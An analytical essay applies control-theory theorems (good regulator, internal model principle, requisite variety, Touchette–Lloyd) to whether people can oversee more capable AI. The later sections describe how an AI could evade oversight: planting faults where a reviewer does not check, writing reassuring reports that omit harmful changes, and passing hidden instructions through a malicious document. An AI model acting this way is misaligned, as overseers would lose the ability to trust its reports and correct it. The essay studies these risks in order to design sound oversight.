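The proof assumes more than this example suggests. *The Internal Model Principle*, an informal walk-through of an abstract version, explains that it counts two states of the whole system as different only if they eventually lead to different controller states. The controller thus never has to model a distinction that makes no difference to it. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, identify four further assumptions:

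- The exosystem runs by itself, and neither the plant nor the controller can influence it. An opponent who adapts to the controller's moves would break this assumption.
- Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches the target and stays there.
- While the system is on target, the controller runs by itself and ignores the plant.
- Once the system has settled, each state of the exosystem goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

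They consider it a strong assumption that the controller ignores the plant while on target. If the system is noisy and the target is a range, the controller must keep reacting to keep the system within it. They also find the one-to-one match with the exosystem hard to justify in practice. Without that match, they can still show that the controller's states follow a simplified version of the whole system, including the plant and the controller, but not that those states follow the exosystem alone. Even then, "model" means a correspondence that an outsider can draw between two systems, not a separate part of the controller.

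Wonham's version with shifting parameters makes another demanding assumption, that the shifts can take the exosystem and the plant through all of their possible states. Slight wear in a heater, for example, would not take them through every state.

The internal model principle also assumes perfect regulation. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) points out that a simple on/off thermostat has no integrator, and that the temperature cycles around the target without settling on it. Most people are happy with such a thermostat, so the principle does not cover much of successful control.

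### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that does cover the on/off thermostat. They begin with a "good set" of all acceptable combinations of controller state and environment state. For the thermostat, this might be every combination in which the room is between 19°C and 25°C. A set of combinations is forward-closed if the system can never leave it once inside. A regulating set is a non-empty, forward-closed set within the good set. If one exists, the controller counts as a good regulator, because the system will stay in the good set forever from at least some starting points.

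Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off when the temperature reaches 24°C, turns it on when the temperature falls to 20°C, and otherwise leaves it alone. The good set isn't forward-closed, because a room at 19°C with the heater off will be at 18°C one step later. But these eight combinations form a regulating set:

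| Heater | Temperatures in the regulating set |
|---|---|
| On | 20, 21, 22, 23°C |
| Off | 21, 22, 23, 24°C |

If the heater is on at 23°C, the room reaches 24°C and the heater goes off. If it is off at 21°C, the room falls to 20°C and the heater comes on. In the other six combinations, the temperature moves by one degree and the heater doesn't change. A room that starts in this set therefore never leaves it.

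An observer can now read the table as a list of beliefs. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is between 20°C and 23°C, and when it is off, between 21°C and 24°C. These beliefs update correctly. If the heater is on, one step of heating brings the room to between 21°C and 24°C. If the sensor then reports 24°C, the thermostat switches to "off", whose range includes 24°C. Otherwise it stays on, and the room is between 21°C and 23°C, which is within the range for "on". Virgo and colleagues allow the controller to discard information, so the new belief may be less precise than the evidence allows, but it is never wrong.

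One theorem covers systems that change in discrete steps without randomness. In these systems, a controller is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The theorem doesn't require perfect regulation or a full view of the environment.

The theorem is this general because it requires very little of the controller. Most of the proof restates "the system never leaves this set" as "these beliefs stay true". The thermostat stores a single bit, while the knowledge that heating warms the room by one degree per step is in the observer's description. The observer also has some choice about which beliefs to attribute to the thermostat. If the table also included 19°C and 24°C with the heater on, and 20°C and 25°C with it off, it would still be a regulating set, so the observer could attribute vaguer beliefs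 to the same thermostat.

Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one state, so the one belief attributed to it never changes, however complicated the door and its users are. A detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects also satisfies the theorem, but the beliefs attributed to the detective would reflect real knowledge of the case. Conant and Ashby concluded that designers should always start by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues explicitly decline to draw that conclusion from their own result.

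### Information shared with the world

Ruffini tries to measure how much a controller and its world have in common, without needing an observer to choose beliefs. He uses algorithmic complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x. A very short program can print a million zeros, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the full list can print the results of a million coin tosses.

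Ruffini treats the world W and the regulator R as programs. The information they share is the number of bits saved by describing them together:

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R)

The regulator "contains a model" if this number exceeds zero by more than a small technical slack. It is a good regulator if it makes the world's output simpler. The size of the improvement, Δ, is the output's complexity with the regulator off minus its complexity with the regulator on.

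To connect the two, Ruffini gives shorter programs a higher prior probability, halving it for each extra bit. He then asks how probable a particular world and regulator are, given the regulated output. Because the world's program can print the unregulated output by itself, it must be at least about as complex as that output. It follows that, for some constant C,

P(W,R | output) ≤ C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

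If the gap is 30 bits and the world and regulator share only 10, the last factor is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Ruffini concludes that a large gap makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator shares little information with the world.

The bound holds for any single pair, but that conclusion doesn't seem to follow from it. Suppose a machine prints a stored list of a million random bits, but prints only zeros while its mute button is held down. A brick on the button creates a gap of about a million bits. But the brick is so simple that it can share only a few bits with anything, because shared information can't exceed the complexity of either part.

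The bound makes this pair extremely improbable, but only because such a complicated machine is itself improbable. Ruffini's probability uses only the regulated output as evidence. Anyone who has also seen the million random bits knows that the machine is complicated, whatever is controlling it, so the low probability is no longer evidence against the brick. The good regulator theorem has the same difficulty when a single action works in every state.

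Ruffini's measure is still useful as a definition, because it covers controllers with any internal design and doesn't require a probability distribution over disturbances. But no program can calculate K exactly, so Ruffini suggests using file-compression software, which gives only an upper limit on the complexity of each output.

### Comparing the theorems

Theorems that cover more controllers generally use a weaker definition of "model". Virgo and colleagues cover every good regulator, so their definition has to be weak enough to apply even to a doorstop. A controller must contain something more substantial if it has to be ready for many different tasks or cancel a changing disturbance with no error. Depending on the theorem, that model may describe the probable state of the system, how the environment responds to actions, or only the source of the disturbance.

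| Theorem | Main assumptions | What "model" means | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* | Optimal decisions; information in two stages; smallest possible storage; many possible decisions | A stored summary equivalent to the posterior over system states | The regulator must store exactly this information |
| Richens and colleagues | Near-optimal success at many multi-step goals; fixed, fully visible environment | Estimates of how each action changes the state | The agent's choices reveal the model, more accurately for longer goals |
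| Internal model principle, in the version of Wonham | Perfect regulation from the error; an exosystem that the controller can't influence | A copy of the process that generates the disturbance or target | The controller must contain the copy, but need not model the whole plant |
| Virgo and colleagues | The system can stay in the good set forever; no randomness | Beliefs that an observer attributes to the controller | Every good regulator has such a model, which may be trivial |
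| Ruffini | The regulator makes the output simpler; shorter programs are more probable | Algorithmic information shared with the world | Pairs that share little have a low probability bound, but a simple regulator can still succeed |

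## How much information does a controller need?

A controller must contain some kind of model, but this doesn't determine how much information it needs or how many different responses it must have. Ashby's law of requisite variety, which some writers cite to argue that unaided human oversight must fail, gives a minimum number of responses. A later theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd gives a minimum amount of information, and it also covers systems that are noisy or partly regulate themselves.

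### Counting disturbances and responses

Suppose a ferry crosses a river to a row of berths. The current carries it between zero and five berths downstream. The pilot can see how strong the current is, and can aim either straight across or three berths upstream. This table gives the berth where the ferry lands, with berth 0 directly opposite and negative numbers upstream:

| Current carries the ferry | Aim straight across | Aim three berths upstream |
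|---|---|---|
| 0 berths | 0 | −3 |
| 1 berth | 1 | −2 |
| 2 berths | 2 | −1 |
| 3 berths | 3 | 0 |
| 4 berths | 4 | 1 |
| 5 berths | 5 | 2 |

If the pilot aims straight across in the three weaker currents and upstream in the three stronger ones, the ferry always lands at berth 0, 1 or 2. No rule can narrow this to two berths. Each berth appears at most once in a column, so with two columns the ferry can reach any one berth in at most two of the six currents, and any two berths in at most four.

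Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, proves the same for every table in which no column repeats an outcome. The number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of actions. Ashby's word for such a number is variety, and if you measure variety in bits, the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(actions)

For the ferry, this is log₂ 6 − log₂ 2 = log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The pilot would need six headings to land at berth 0 every time, but only two if any of the three berths will do.

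The law gives only a minimum, and the regulator can't reach it with some tables. If the pilot's second heading pointed ten berths upstream, the two columns would have no berth in common, so the ferry could still end up in six different places.

Ashby stresses that the law does not depend on experiment. It concerns the possible arrangements of a table, so no new device could overturn it, just as no discovery could let you arrange three objects in a square. But we can learn which table describes a real system only by experiment.

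A pilot with six headings is no better off in thick fog. Ashby also proves a version of the law in terms of entropy, which takes this into account. Let S be the current, R the heading and Z the berth. For any given heading, different currents lead to different berths, so someone who knows only the heading is exactly as uncertain about the berth as about the current. Someone who doesn't know the heading is at least as uncertain about the berth. Therefore

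H(Z) ≥ H(Z|R) = H(S|R) = H(S) − I(S;R)

A pilot who chooses among six headings by rolling a die has plenty of variety, but the heading carries no information about the current, so which berth the ship reaches is at least as uncertain as the current was. In Ashby's terms, a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

One of his exercises applies this to a general facing ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits per letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of what the general would need to counter every manoeuvre. Even with perfect intelligence, the general could not counter them all, because he can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day.

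### Systems that absorb disturbances

The law assumes that, under any fixed action, different disturbances give different outcomes. Suppose the harbour replaces its berths with funnel-shaped docks, each two berths wide, and passengers care only which dock they reach. A pilot who always aims straight across, ignoring the current, now ends up at one of three docks instead of one of six berths. If a single dock spanned all six berths, the pilot would never need to observe the current.

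When an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, Ashby's proof gives a weaker limit:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(actions) − log₂ k

Ashby compares a tortoise with a fencer. The tortoise's shell reduces all sorts of bites and blows to almost nothing, so the tortoise doesn't have to tell them apart. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent closely and match each thrust with the right parry.

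People often quote the law without this last term, as the claim that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Heylighen and Joslyn point out in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, that this version is false in general. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements. Those two actions are normally enough for it to find food and escape poisons in quite a complicated environment.

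### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Ashby's correction assumes that the system absorbs disturbances to the same extent under every action. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) drops this assumption. Touchette and Lloyd published a first version of their theorem in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000).

They compare the state of a system before and after the controller acts, so here S is the earlier state and Z the later one. A blind policy chooses its action without any information about S, like a handbrake that applies the same force whatever the car is doing. Let B be the largest reduction in entropy that any blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution of states. Then every controller satisfies

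H(S) − H(Z) ≤ B + I(S;R)

The proof takes four steps:

1. Pick one action, r, and look only at the cases in which the controller takes it. Within these cases the controller always does the same thing, so it acts like a blind policy that starts from the distribution P(S|r). It therefore reduces the entropy by at most B.
2. The same holds for every action, so it holds on average: H(S|R) − H(Z|R) ≤ B.
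3. Knowing the action can't make the final state more uncertain on average, so H(Z) is at least H(Z|R), and therefore at least H(S|R) − B.
4. Subtracting this from H(S) gives H(S) − H(Z) ≤ H(S) − H(S|R) + B, which equals I(S;R) + B.

If every fixed action merely rearranges the states, B is zero and the theorem gives the same limit as Ashby's law.

The definition of B has to cover every starting distribution, because in step 1 the controller's information has already narrowed down the state. *Proof Explained*, a walk-through of the theorem, describes a system where this matters. The state is a five-bit string, and the controller enters another. If the two match, the state becomes 00000. Otherwise, it becomes one of the other 31 strings at random.

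Suppose the state is equally likely to be 01010 or 10101. A controller that sees which one it is can always match it, removing 1 bit of entropy with 1 bit of information. A blind controller guesses wrong half the time, which raises the entropy from 1 bit to 3.48 bits. B is the best blind result from any start, which is zero, for a state that is already certain. This gives the correct limit of 1 bit. If B were the best blind result from this particular start, it would be −2.48 bits, and the theorem would wrongly imply that even the controller that sees the state must raise the entropy.

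### Two five-bit examples

Let the state be a random string of five bits, so that H(S) is 5 bits, and let the action be another string of five bits. The system XORs the two, so a 1 in the action flips the corresponding bit of the state and a 0 leaves it alone. Any fixed action only rearranges the 32 possible strings, so B is zero. A controller that sees some of the bits can copy them into its action, which turns each of them into 0. If the state is 10110 and the controller sees the first two bits, it enters 10000 and the result is 00110. The first two bits of the result are certain to be 0 and the other three are still random, so each bit the controller sees removes exactly one bit of entropy.

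The same holds for partial information in the one-bit version that Touchette and Lloyd analyse. A sensor that misreads a fair coin toss one time in ten provides 0.53 bits of information, and the controller removes exactly that much entropy.

*Proof Explained* also analyses a string-matching game. A computer picks a random string of five bits, and a player enters a string. The outcome is 00000 if the two match and the computer's string otherwise. A player who sees nothing might as well always enter 11111. A player who sees the first few bits copies them and enters 1s for the rest.

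| Bits seen | Entropy left, XOR | Entropy left, string-matching | Minimum that the theorem allows in string-matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.94 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.85 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.64 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.11 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.83 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In string-matching, B is 1 bit. A blind player can achieve this if the computer picks only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, because entering 11111 then always produces 00000.

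The limit is exact for XOR but loose for string-matching, for two reasons. First, B comes from an unusually favourable start. With all 32 strings equally likely, a blind player removes only 0.06 bits, not 1. Second, step 3 of the proof allows H(Z) to be as low as H(Z|R), which happens only if the outcome reveals nothing about the action. This is true in XOR, because the controller turns every bit it sees into 0. In string-matching, the outcome does reveal something about the action, because a wrong guess leaves the computer's string as it was, including the bits that the player saw and copied.

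This matters when inferring how much a controller knows from its success. A player who sees four bits removes 2.17 bits of entropy, but the theorem then implies only that the player had at least 1.17 bits of information. *Proof Explained* suggests testing the player on different starting distributions. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player wins every time and removes all 4 bits of entropy, which proves that the player had at least 3 bits of information.

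The theorem limits the total reduction in entropy, but it doesn't limit the reduction from each extra bit of information. The table also shows this, since the fifth bit in string-matching removes 2.83 bits of entropy. The common summary of the theorem, that each extra bit of information removes at most one extra bit of entropy, is therefore wrong.

A small amount of information can therefore make an enormous difference. Suppose a computer holds a million random bits and will erase them for anyone who enters a random 50-bit password. Someone who knows the password can remove a million bits of entropy, while someone who doesn't will almost certainly remove none. This is consistent with the theorem because B is about a million, since a blind policy could erase everything if the starting situation were one where the password was always the one it entered.

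### Sensing and acting often enough

So far the controller has acted only once, but if disturbances keep arriving, it must also keep up with them. Chin and colleagues call this temporal variety in their 2026 paper on loss of control. A heating system may be powerful enough for any blizzard, but it won't keep a room within its temperature range if the thermostat takes a reading only once a year or the heater responds too slowly. Chin and colleagues extend the idea to democracies, where elections may be too far apart to correct a government's mistakes in time.

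Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They think this takes requisite variety, the ability to set and change goals, a working control loop, and sufficient alignment between the goals of the different parts of a system. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A heater that its owner has set never to run at full power has less variety in practice than its engineering allows, and the variety it has in practice must match the disturbances.

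Touchette and Lloyd give a version of their theorem for continuous time. The rate at which a controller reduces entropy is at most the rate that blind control could achieve plus the rate at which the controller gathers new information. Suppose that under any fixed action, the number of equally likely states doubles every minute. Uncertainty then grows by one bit a minute, and a controller that receives less information than that cannot stop the growth, however much it knew at the start.

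In one simulation, a controller held a chaotic system near an unstable point from step 50 to step 150. The erratic motion returned as soon as the controller was switched off. An overseer of such a system can't make up for long absences with one very thorough inspection.

### Amplifying the controller

A controller with too little capacity can get help from a machine. Ashby's example is a water bath whose temperature needs correcting 100 times a day for a year. If each correction is a choice between warmer and cooler, the owner faces 36,500 one-bit decisions. Building a thermostat might take 1,000 bits of design choices, and it then makes all the corrections. The owner's 1,000 bits have produced 36,500 bits of regulation, roughly a 36-fold amplification.

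This doesn't break the law, because the thermostat gets the rest of its information directly from the water. Ashby compares the owner to a crane driver, whose muscles only move a lever while an engine lifts the load. He also imagines twenty men who have to keep two thousand rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They can't adjust every room by hand, but they may be able to maintain two thousand air-conditioners. Because the air-conditioners respond to changes in the rooms, the men only have to respond to the air-conditioners.

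Ashby suggested that people might use their present powers to build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with society's ills.

Amplification works best when the disturbances are repetitive, because one design can then handle thousands of them. It also makes the owner dependent on the design. If the owner wires the thermostat backwards, it will make 36,500 wrong corrections, and the owner will need some other way to notice. An overseer can also add capacity by getting better information, for example with tools that examine a model's internal workings.

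### Reducing the variety

If the controller's capacity is fixed, the only option left is to give it less to deal with. Sometimes the disturbances are less varied than they look. If the pilot learned from harbour records that the current only carried the ferry zero or three berths, two headings would be enough to reach berth 0 every time. Ashby calls such a pattern a constraint and says that finding one can make regulation possible where it had been impossible.

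People can also impose constraints. A delivery company could give its drivers complete freedom over routes, hours and cargo, but Chin and colleagues note that companies rarely want to, because it creates more ways for drivers to work against the company's goals. Restrictions make the system simpler to supervise but remove some of the flexibility that makes drivers useful. For example, a driver who must follow a fixed route can't go around a closed road.

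A third possibility is to accept more outcomes, which Ashby considers somewhat trivial but not to be forgotten. He gives the example of an ecologist who can't control every infection and has to choose between the viral and the bacterial ones. The law limits the total amount of control, but the ecologist can still use it where it matters most.

### Information and computation

These results measure how much information a controller needs, not how hard it is to work out the right action. A controller can have all the information it needs and still fail. In the string-matching game, a player who sees all five bits but enters the opposite of each one never matches the computer's string. The player's action has 5 bits of mutual information with the state, the maximum possible, but removes no entropy.

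Touchette and Lloyd give a less obvious example, in which a controller uses a noisy measurement of an object's position to move it to a target. If the noise is as large as the object's typical distance from the target, the measurement carries half a bit of information. A controller that moves the object the full measured distance gains nothing, because it replaces the original error with an equally large one. Moving the object only half that distance removes the full half bit of uncertainty about its position.

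The time needed to find the right action can also vary enormously for the same number of bits. Ashby imagines searching for one particular atom among about 10⁷³ in the visible universe, a selection of about 243 bits. Testing a million atoms a second would be hopeless. But if you asked one question a second, first which half of the universe contained the atom, then which half of that half, and so on, you would find it in just over four minutes.

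Whether such a shortcut exists depends on the problem. Ashby considers a machine with 50 dials, each with 25 positions, and only one correct combination. You need at most 1,250 trials if you can test each dial separately, but up to about 10⁷⁰ if you can test only complete combinations.

In chess, both players see the whole board. A position takes fewer than 200 bits to describe, and specifying a legal move takes fewer than eight. A beginner playing a grandmaster therefore has all the information the theorems could require, but will still lose.

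## Do these theorems rule out overseeing a more capable AI?

Whether these theorems rule out oversight depends partly on whether overseeing an AI is more like refereeing a chess game or more like playing against the AI. An arbiter can be a much weaker player than either grandmaster and still reject every illegal move, because the job requires knowing the rules and watching the board, but not understanding the players' plans. An opponent who wants to stop a grandmaster from winning needs far more skill at chess.

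### The case that they do

Besides arguing that people can't model a superintelligence, Yampolskiy derives a dilemma from Ashby's law of requisite variety. The real world presents nearly endless possibilities, so a superintelligence would need to be able to create new knowledge to behave safely in it. But any limit on what it produces would also remove the variety it needs.

In one of his proofs that complete control is impossible, an AI that must follow every order is told "Disobey!", which it can't obey whatever it does. He accepts that people could trade some capability for some control, and that the resulting system might be very useful and pose only limited risk. But he considers partial safety inadequate when human extinction is possible.

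Telukunta and colleagues make a claim about ordinary companies. The number of things that a group of agents might do multiplies with every extra agent, tool and degree of freedom, while a person's capacity to respond stays fixed. They conclude that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". Their condition for adequate oversight is

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

where V is variety and G is the gain from tools such as automated triage and summaries. The condition must hold at the busiest moment, not just on average. They also describe a paradox: the easier a company makes it to deploy agents, the faster its need for oversight grows. Ten agents form 45 pairs that could interfere with each other, while 100 agents form 4,950.

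In *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, Li and Lu (2026) require the overseer, which they call a gate, to distinguish as many classes of behaviour as the system shows. They measure the variety of the system's behaviour as log₂(1 + Mq) bits, where M is the number of kinds of task and q is the share of them the system has mastered. For a thousand kinds of task, that is about 9 bits when the system has mastered half of them and about 10 bits when it has mastered them all.

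In their model, a gate that falls behind also starts to decay faster, because failing supervision becomes less effective. Past a tipping point it collapses, and restoring it takes much more effort than maintaining it would have. As evidence that human gates are weak, they cite two randomised trials in which reviewers found only 21% to 30% of errors. At those rates, catching at least 95% of errors would take roughly 8 to 13 reviewers working independently.

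Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor and outperforms it, looks like a counterexample. Li and Lu reply that this is "teaching" rather than "guarding", because the weak supervisor only provides a signal to learn from and doesn't cover everything the strong model might do.

### Regulator, system and outcome in oversight

To apply the theorems, one has to say what each symbol stands for. This is one way to do it for an engineer who reviews a coding agent's work:

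| Symbol | Meaning in the theorem | Meaning in the review |
|---|---|---|
| S | State of the regulated system | The changes the agent proposes, and the circumstances that determine whether they are safe |
| R | The regulator's action | Accept, reject, ask for a correction, or cut off the agent's access |
| Z | Outcome | What happens to the website and its users |
| p(s) | Probability of each state | How often the agent proposes each kind of change in each kind of circumstance |

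The regulator is whoever or whatever chooses R. It could be the engineer, a team, or people working with software. The good regulator theorem assumes that the regulator sees all of S. The engineer sees the changed lines and the test results, but not every circumstance the code will run in, and perhaps not why the agent wrote it.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, points out that the theorem applies only to a supervisor that senses, decides and can affect future states. It doesn't cover an inspector who reads last year's logs and can't change anything. Janssen also uses requisite variety to argue that occasional audits are inadequate as the only oversight of agents that keep choosing new paths, but calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof".

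Janssen credits Anthony Aguirre with an earlier version of the argument that it is the overseer that needs a model, applied to superintelligent agents and civilisation as a whole. According to the subtitle of Aguirre's *Control Inversion*, which the newsletter Import AI (2025) covered, such agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

One can also treat the AI as the regulator and the world as the system it regulates. The theorem would then require the AI to have a model of the world, and Yampolskiy quotes researchers who conclude from Ashby's work that an AI's goals must model human ethical intuitions. He objects that people must be the ones controlling the machines. But the owner of a thermostat controls a room's temperature without responding to each draught. Chin and colleagues define control as people's ability to set and achieve their goals, so by that definition people could remain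 in control without directing everything an AI does.

### Acceptable outcomes instead of predictable ones

Suppose a coding agent proposes one of a thousand equally likely changes, of which 990 would be useful and 10 harmful. A reviewer can accept or reject the change. Counting only whether the result is a benefit, no change or harm, here are three possible reviewers:

| Reviewer | Benefit | No change | Harm | Entropy of the outcome |
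|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0.08 bits |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 bits |
| Rejects only harmful changes | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0.08 bits |

Conant and Ashby's standard is to minimise entropy. By that standard, the best reviewer rejects every change without needing to read any of them, and a reviewer who makes no mistakes does no better than one who accepts everything. Minimising entropy is therefore the wrong goal for this kind of oversight, and a theorem about what that goal requires doesn't establish what a good reviewer needs.

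The reviewer also doesn't need a thousand responses, because rejection has the same result for all thousand changes, like the tortoise's shell in Ashby's comparison. Telukunta and colleagues' condition doesn't account for such responses. It matches Ashby's law only when a single outcome is acceptable and no response gives the same outcome for two different behaviours, and an overseer who can veto is much less constrained than that.

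A veto helps only if it comes in time and doing nothing is safe. Switching off an autopilot just before landing could cause the crash the overseer wanted to prevent. An overseer who has to repair faulty work may need a different response to each fault, in which case the law demands much more of the overseer.

### How coarse the model can be

Identifying which of the thousand changes the agent proposed takes about 10 bits. Determining whether that change is harmful takes only 0.08 bits on average, because nearly all the changes belong to one of the two groups, harmful or harmless. The reviewer's model can leave out the differences between changes in the same group.

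Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, state this condition for AI judges, which are models that check another model's output. Let w be everything the output had to respect, such as its source documents, and let a(y, w) say whether output y is acceptable given w. A judge's model h is adequate if

h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every y

A model can treat two situations as the same if they never require different verdicts. If it treats two situations that require different verdicts as the same, the judge will be wrong in one of them, however capable the judge is.

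In one of their examples, a user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor. The assistant had retrieved three passages about house extensions, and it answered that they didn't include this figure. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. Once the researchers showed it the passages, the judge pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot.

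Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested how much this matters with three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold. On a benchmark of claims to check against documents, the judges' balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the documents and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. Guessing gives 50%. A judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source.

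These results fit the idea that a coarse model can be enough if it keeps the right distinctions. They do little to confirm the theory, since most of the numerical predictions derived from it failed. Checking text against a readable source is also much easier than judging a plan that nobody has tried.

It can be hard to know in advance which distinctions to keep. In a scenario from Janssen, one agent can read confidential documents about a deal, and another can message a trading desk. A log shows that the first agent read the documents, that the second sent a message, and that both actions were permitted, but not whether information from the documents reached the traders. An overseer with only this log can't tell a serious leak from an innocent message, even if both agents are simple.

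### People with tools

Telukunta and colleagues reject only unaided oversight, and the theorems don't require the regulator to be a person working alone. Chin and colleagues also allow the decision-maker to be a group of people together with their tools.

The mathematics behind the word "unaided" is weaker than it looks. With A for the agents' behaviour and O for the oversight system, Telukunta and colleagues first write the requirement as

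H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

The right-hand side is the mutual information between A and O, which can't exceed the entropy of O. Every overseer therefore satisfies this inequality, even one who ignores the agents and tosses coins, so the inequality can't show that any overseer will fail. The inequality with G does rule out some overseers, but the result depends on which behaviours one counts as different.

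In their proposed design, software handles routine cases and passes the exceptions to people. Instead of the full record of an agent's actions, a supervisor sees what the agent was trying to do, how far it strayed from normal behaviour and a suggested remedy. This is a deliberately coarse model, and people depend on whoever or whatever prepares it. Telukunta and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which a malicious document gives an agent hidden instructions, and the resulting summaries hide the manipulation from the human reviewers.

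Yampolskiy expects combining people with machines to fail for another reason. He predicts that as the machine improves, the human part will become a bottleneck that contributes nothing, and people will eventually remove it. This may be right, but it is a prediction about what people will choose to do. A law or a company's rules could keep a human decision in place precisely because it is slow.

Training can also extend an overseer's reach. A weak supervisor who trains a strong system may be amplifying a small effort, as Ashby's thermostat owner does. If so, teaching is one way to get the variety that guarding needs, and Li and Lu's distinction doesn't rule this out.

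They do have a separate objection. The gate must be independent of the system it guards, and a system that has learned to judge its own behaviour is not an independent check on itself. Their example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose safety interlock failed after designers moved it into the software that ran the machine. If the same training gives a system both a bad habit and a tolerance for that habit, the overseer can't use the system's self-assessment to detect the habit.

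### Restricting what the system can do

An overseer can also reduce the variety of the system. An agent that makes five tool calls in a row has 100,000 possible sequences if it can choose among ten tools, but only 243 if it can choose among three. The restriction reduces the maximum variety from 16.6 bits to 7.9. Telukunta and colleagues recommend such limits and suggest enforcing them where the agent requests access, instead of relying on the instructions given to the agent.

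Li and Lu's formula makes restriction look especially promising. The share of tasks that a system has mastered can't exceed 100%, so for a fixed range of tasks the variety can't exceed log₂(1 + M). They conclude that the upper limit on the resources oversight requires depends on the system's scope, which its developers choose, and not on its capability. If this were right, people could keep overseeing an ever more capable system by keeping its range of tasks fixed.

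But the formula counts only kinds of task, so a system's variety doesn't change if it discovers a hundred new ways to finish an old task, some of them dangerous. Li and Lu accept that their conclusion depends on the formula, and they note that the measured costs of real audits rise faster with scope than the formula predicts.

Li and Lu haven't verified any of their claims on a real system. Their model also assumes that the productivity of oversight stays constant. They write that oversight might keep up indefinitely if AI auditing tools improved along with the systems they audit. Their paper therefore supports the claim that greater capability doesn't automatically bring control, but not the claim that control must eventually fail.

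### A system that chooses what the overseer sees

The good regulator theorem assumes that the states have fixed probabilities. That is reasonable for a disturbance like wind, which doesn't react to the regulator, but a capable AI might learn how its overseer works and act accordingly.

The 1970 conclusion that an optimal regulator never needs randomness doesn't apply when an opponent can anticipate the regulator. Suppose a reviewer has time to check only one of two parts of a program. If faults arise by accident and 70% of them are in the first part, the reviewer should check that part every time and will catch 70% of faults. But if a system plants faults deliberately and knows which part the reviewer checks, it will put them in the other part and the reviewer will never catch them. A reviewer who chooses by coin toss will catch half of the faults wherever the system puts them.

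The opponent may also control the overseer's information. If an agent writes a report X on its own work, and the overseer sees nothing else, then

I(S;R) ≤ I(S;X)

The data-processing inequality, which Kumar and colleagues also use, implies that no analysis of a report can recover a distinction the report doesn't contain. If an agent writes the same reassuring summary for safe and harmful changes, the overseer can't tell from the summary which is which. Ashby's limit still applies, and the system being overseen can tighten it by leaving such distinctions out of its reports.

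*The Human Substitution Test as a Terminal Diagnosis for AI Evaluations* suggests judging a check on an AI by imagining a strategic human in the AI's place. An exam works well for a French translator, who has no reason to hide the ability to translate. It is harder to find out whether an adviser subtly steers clients towards choices that benefit the adviser's employer. If a check wouldn't work on a strategic person, the essay argues, it works on an AI only until the AI is capable enough to defeat it. The essay claims only that the comparison gives a minimum for the problem's difficulty, not that AI systems will behave like strategic people.

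This seems to me the best reason for pessimism, but it isn't a proof of failure.

An overseer can get information through channels the system doesn't control, such as tests on a separate machine, and can make inspections unpredictable. *Evaluation as a Cooperation Enabling Tool*, an essay on the game theory of AI testing, adds that testing is much less useful alone than combined with tools such as commitments, reputation and penalties.

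### A one-bit verdict can take months

An overseer can fail even when nobody hides anything from them. Suppose an AI submits a 300-page proof of a new theorem, and a mathematician has to accept or reject it. If the proof is as likely to be right as wrong, the correct verdict carries exactly one bit of information. The mathematician could still get it wrong, even though the text contains everything needed to determine it.

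If the mathematician can check five pages a day, checking the proof takes sixty working days. One false step on page 211 may invalidate the whole argument, so checking a sample of the pages isn't enough. Some steps may also rely on ideas that would take the mathematician years to learn. A mathematician who runs out of time must guess whether the proof is correct, despite having had all the information from the start.

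The theorems set no limit on computation, so they neither predict this failure nor rule it out. The failure gives pessimists a stronger argument than the one from modelling, but that argument is not based on control theory.

The number of bits in a verdict is also a poor guide to its value. Kumar and colleagues note that a score from 1 to 5 carries at most 2.32 bits. They had models revise their answers after feedback in several formats, and found that the accuracy of the feedback mattered more than how many bits it could carry. In one experiment, the models' original answers met 84% of the requirements in their instructions. Revised answers met 70% after feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, 87% when the models were simply told to revise, and 90% when they were given an accurate list of the unmet requirements. An overseer's confident but mistaken corrections can therefore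 leave a model's work worse than if the overseer had sent none.

### Must evaluations grow as complex as what they test?

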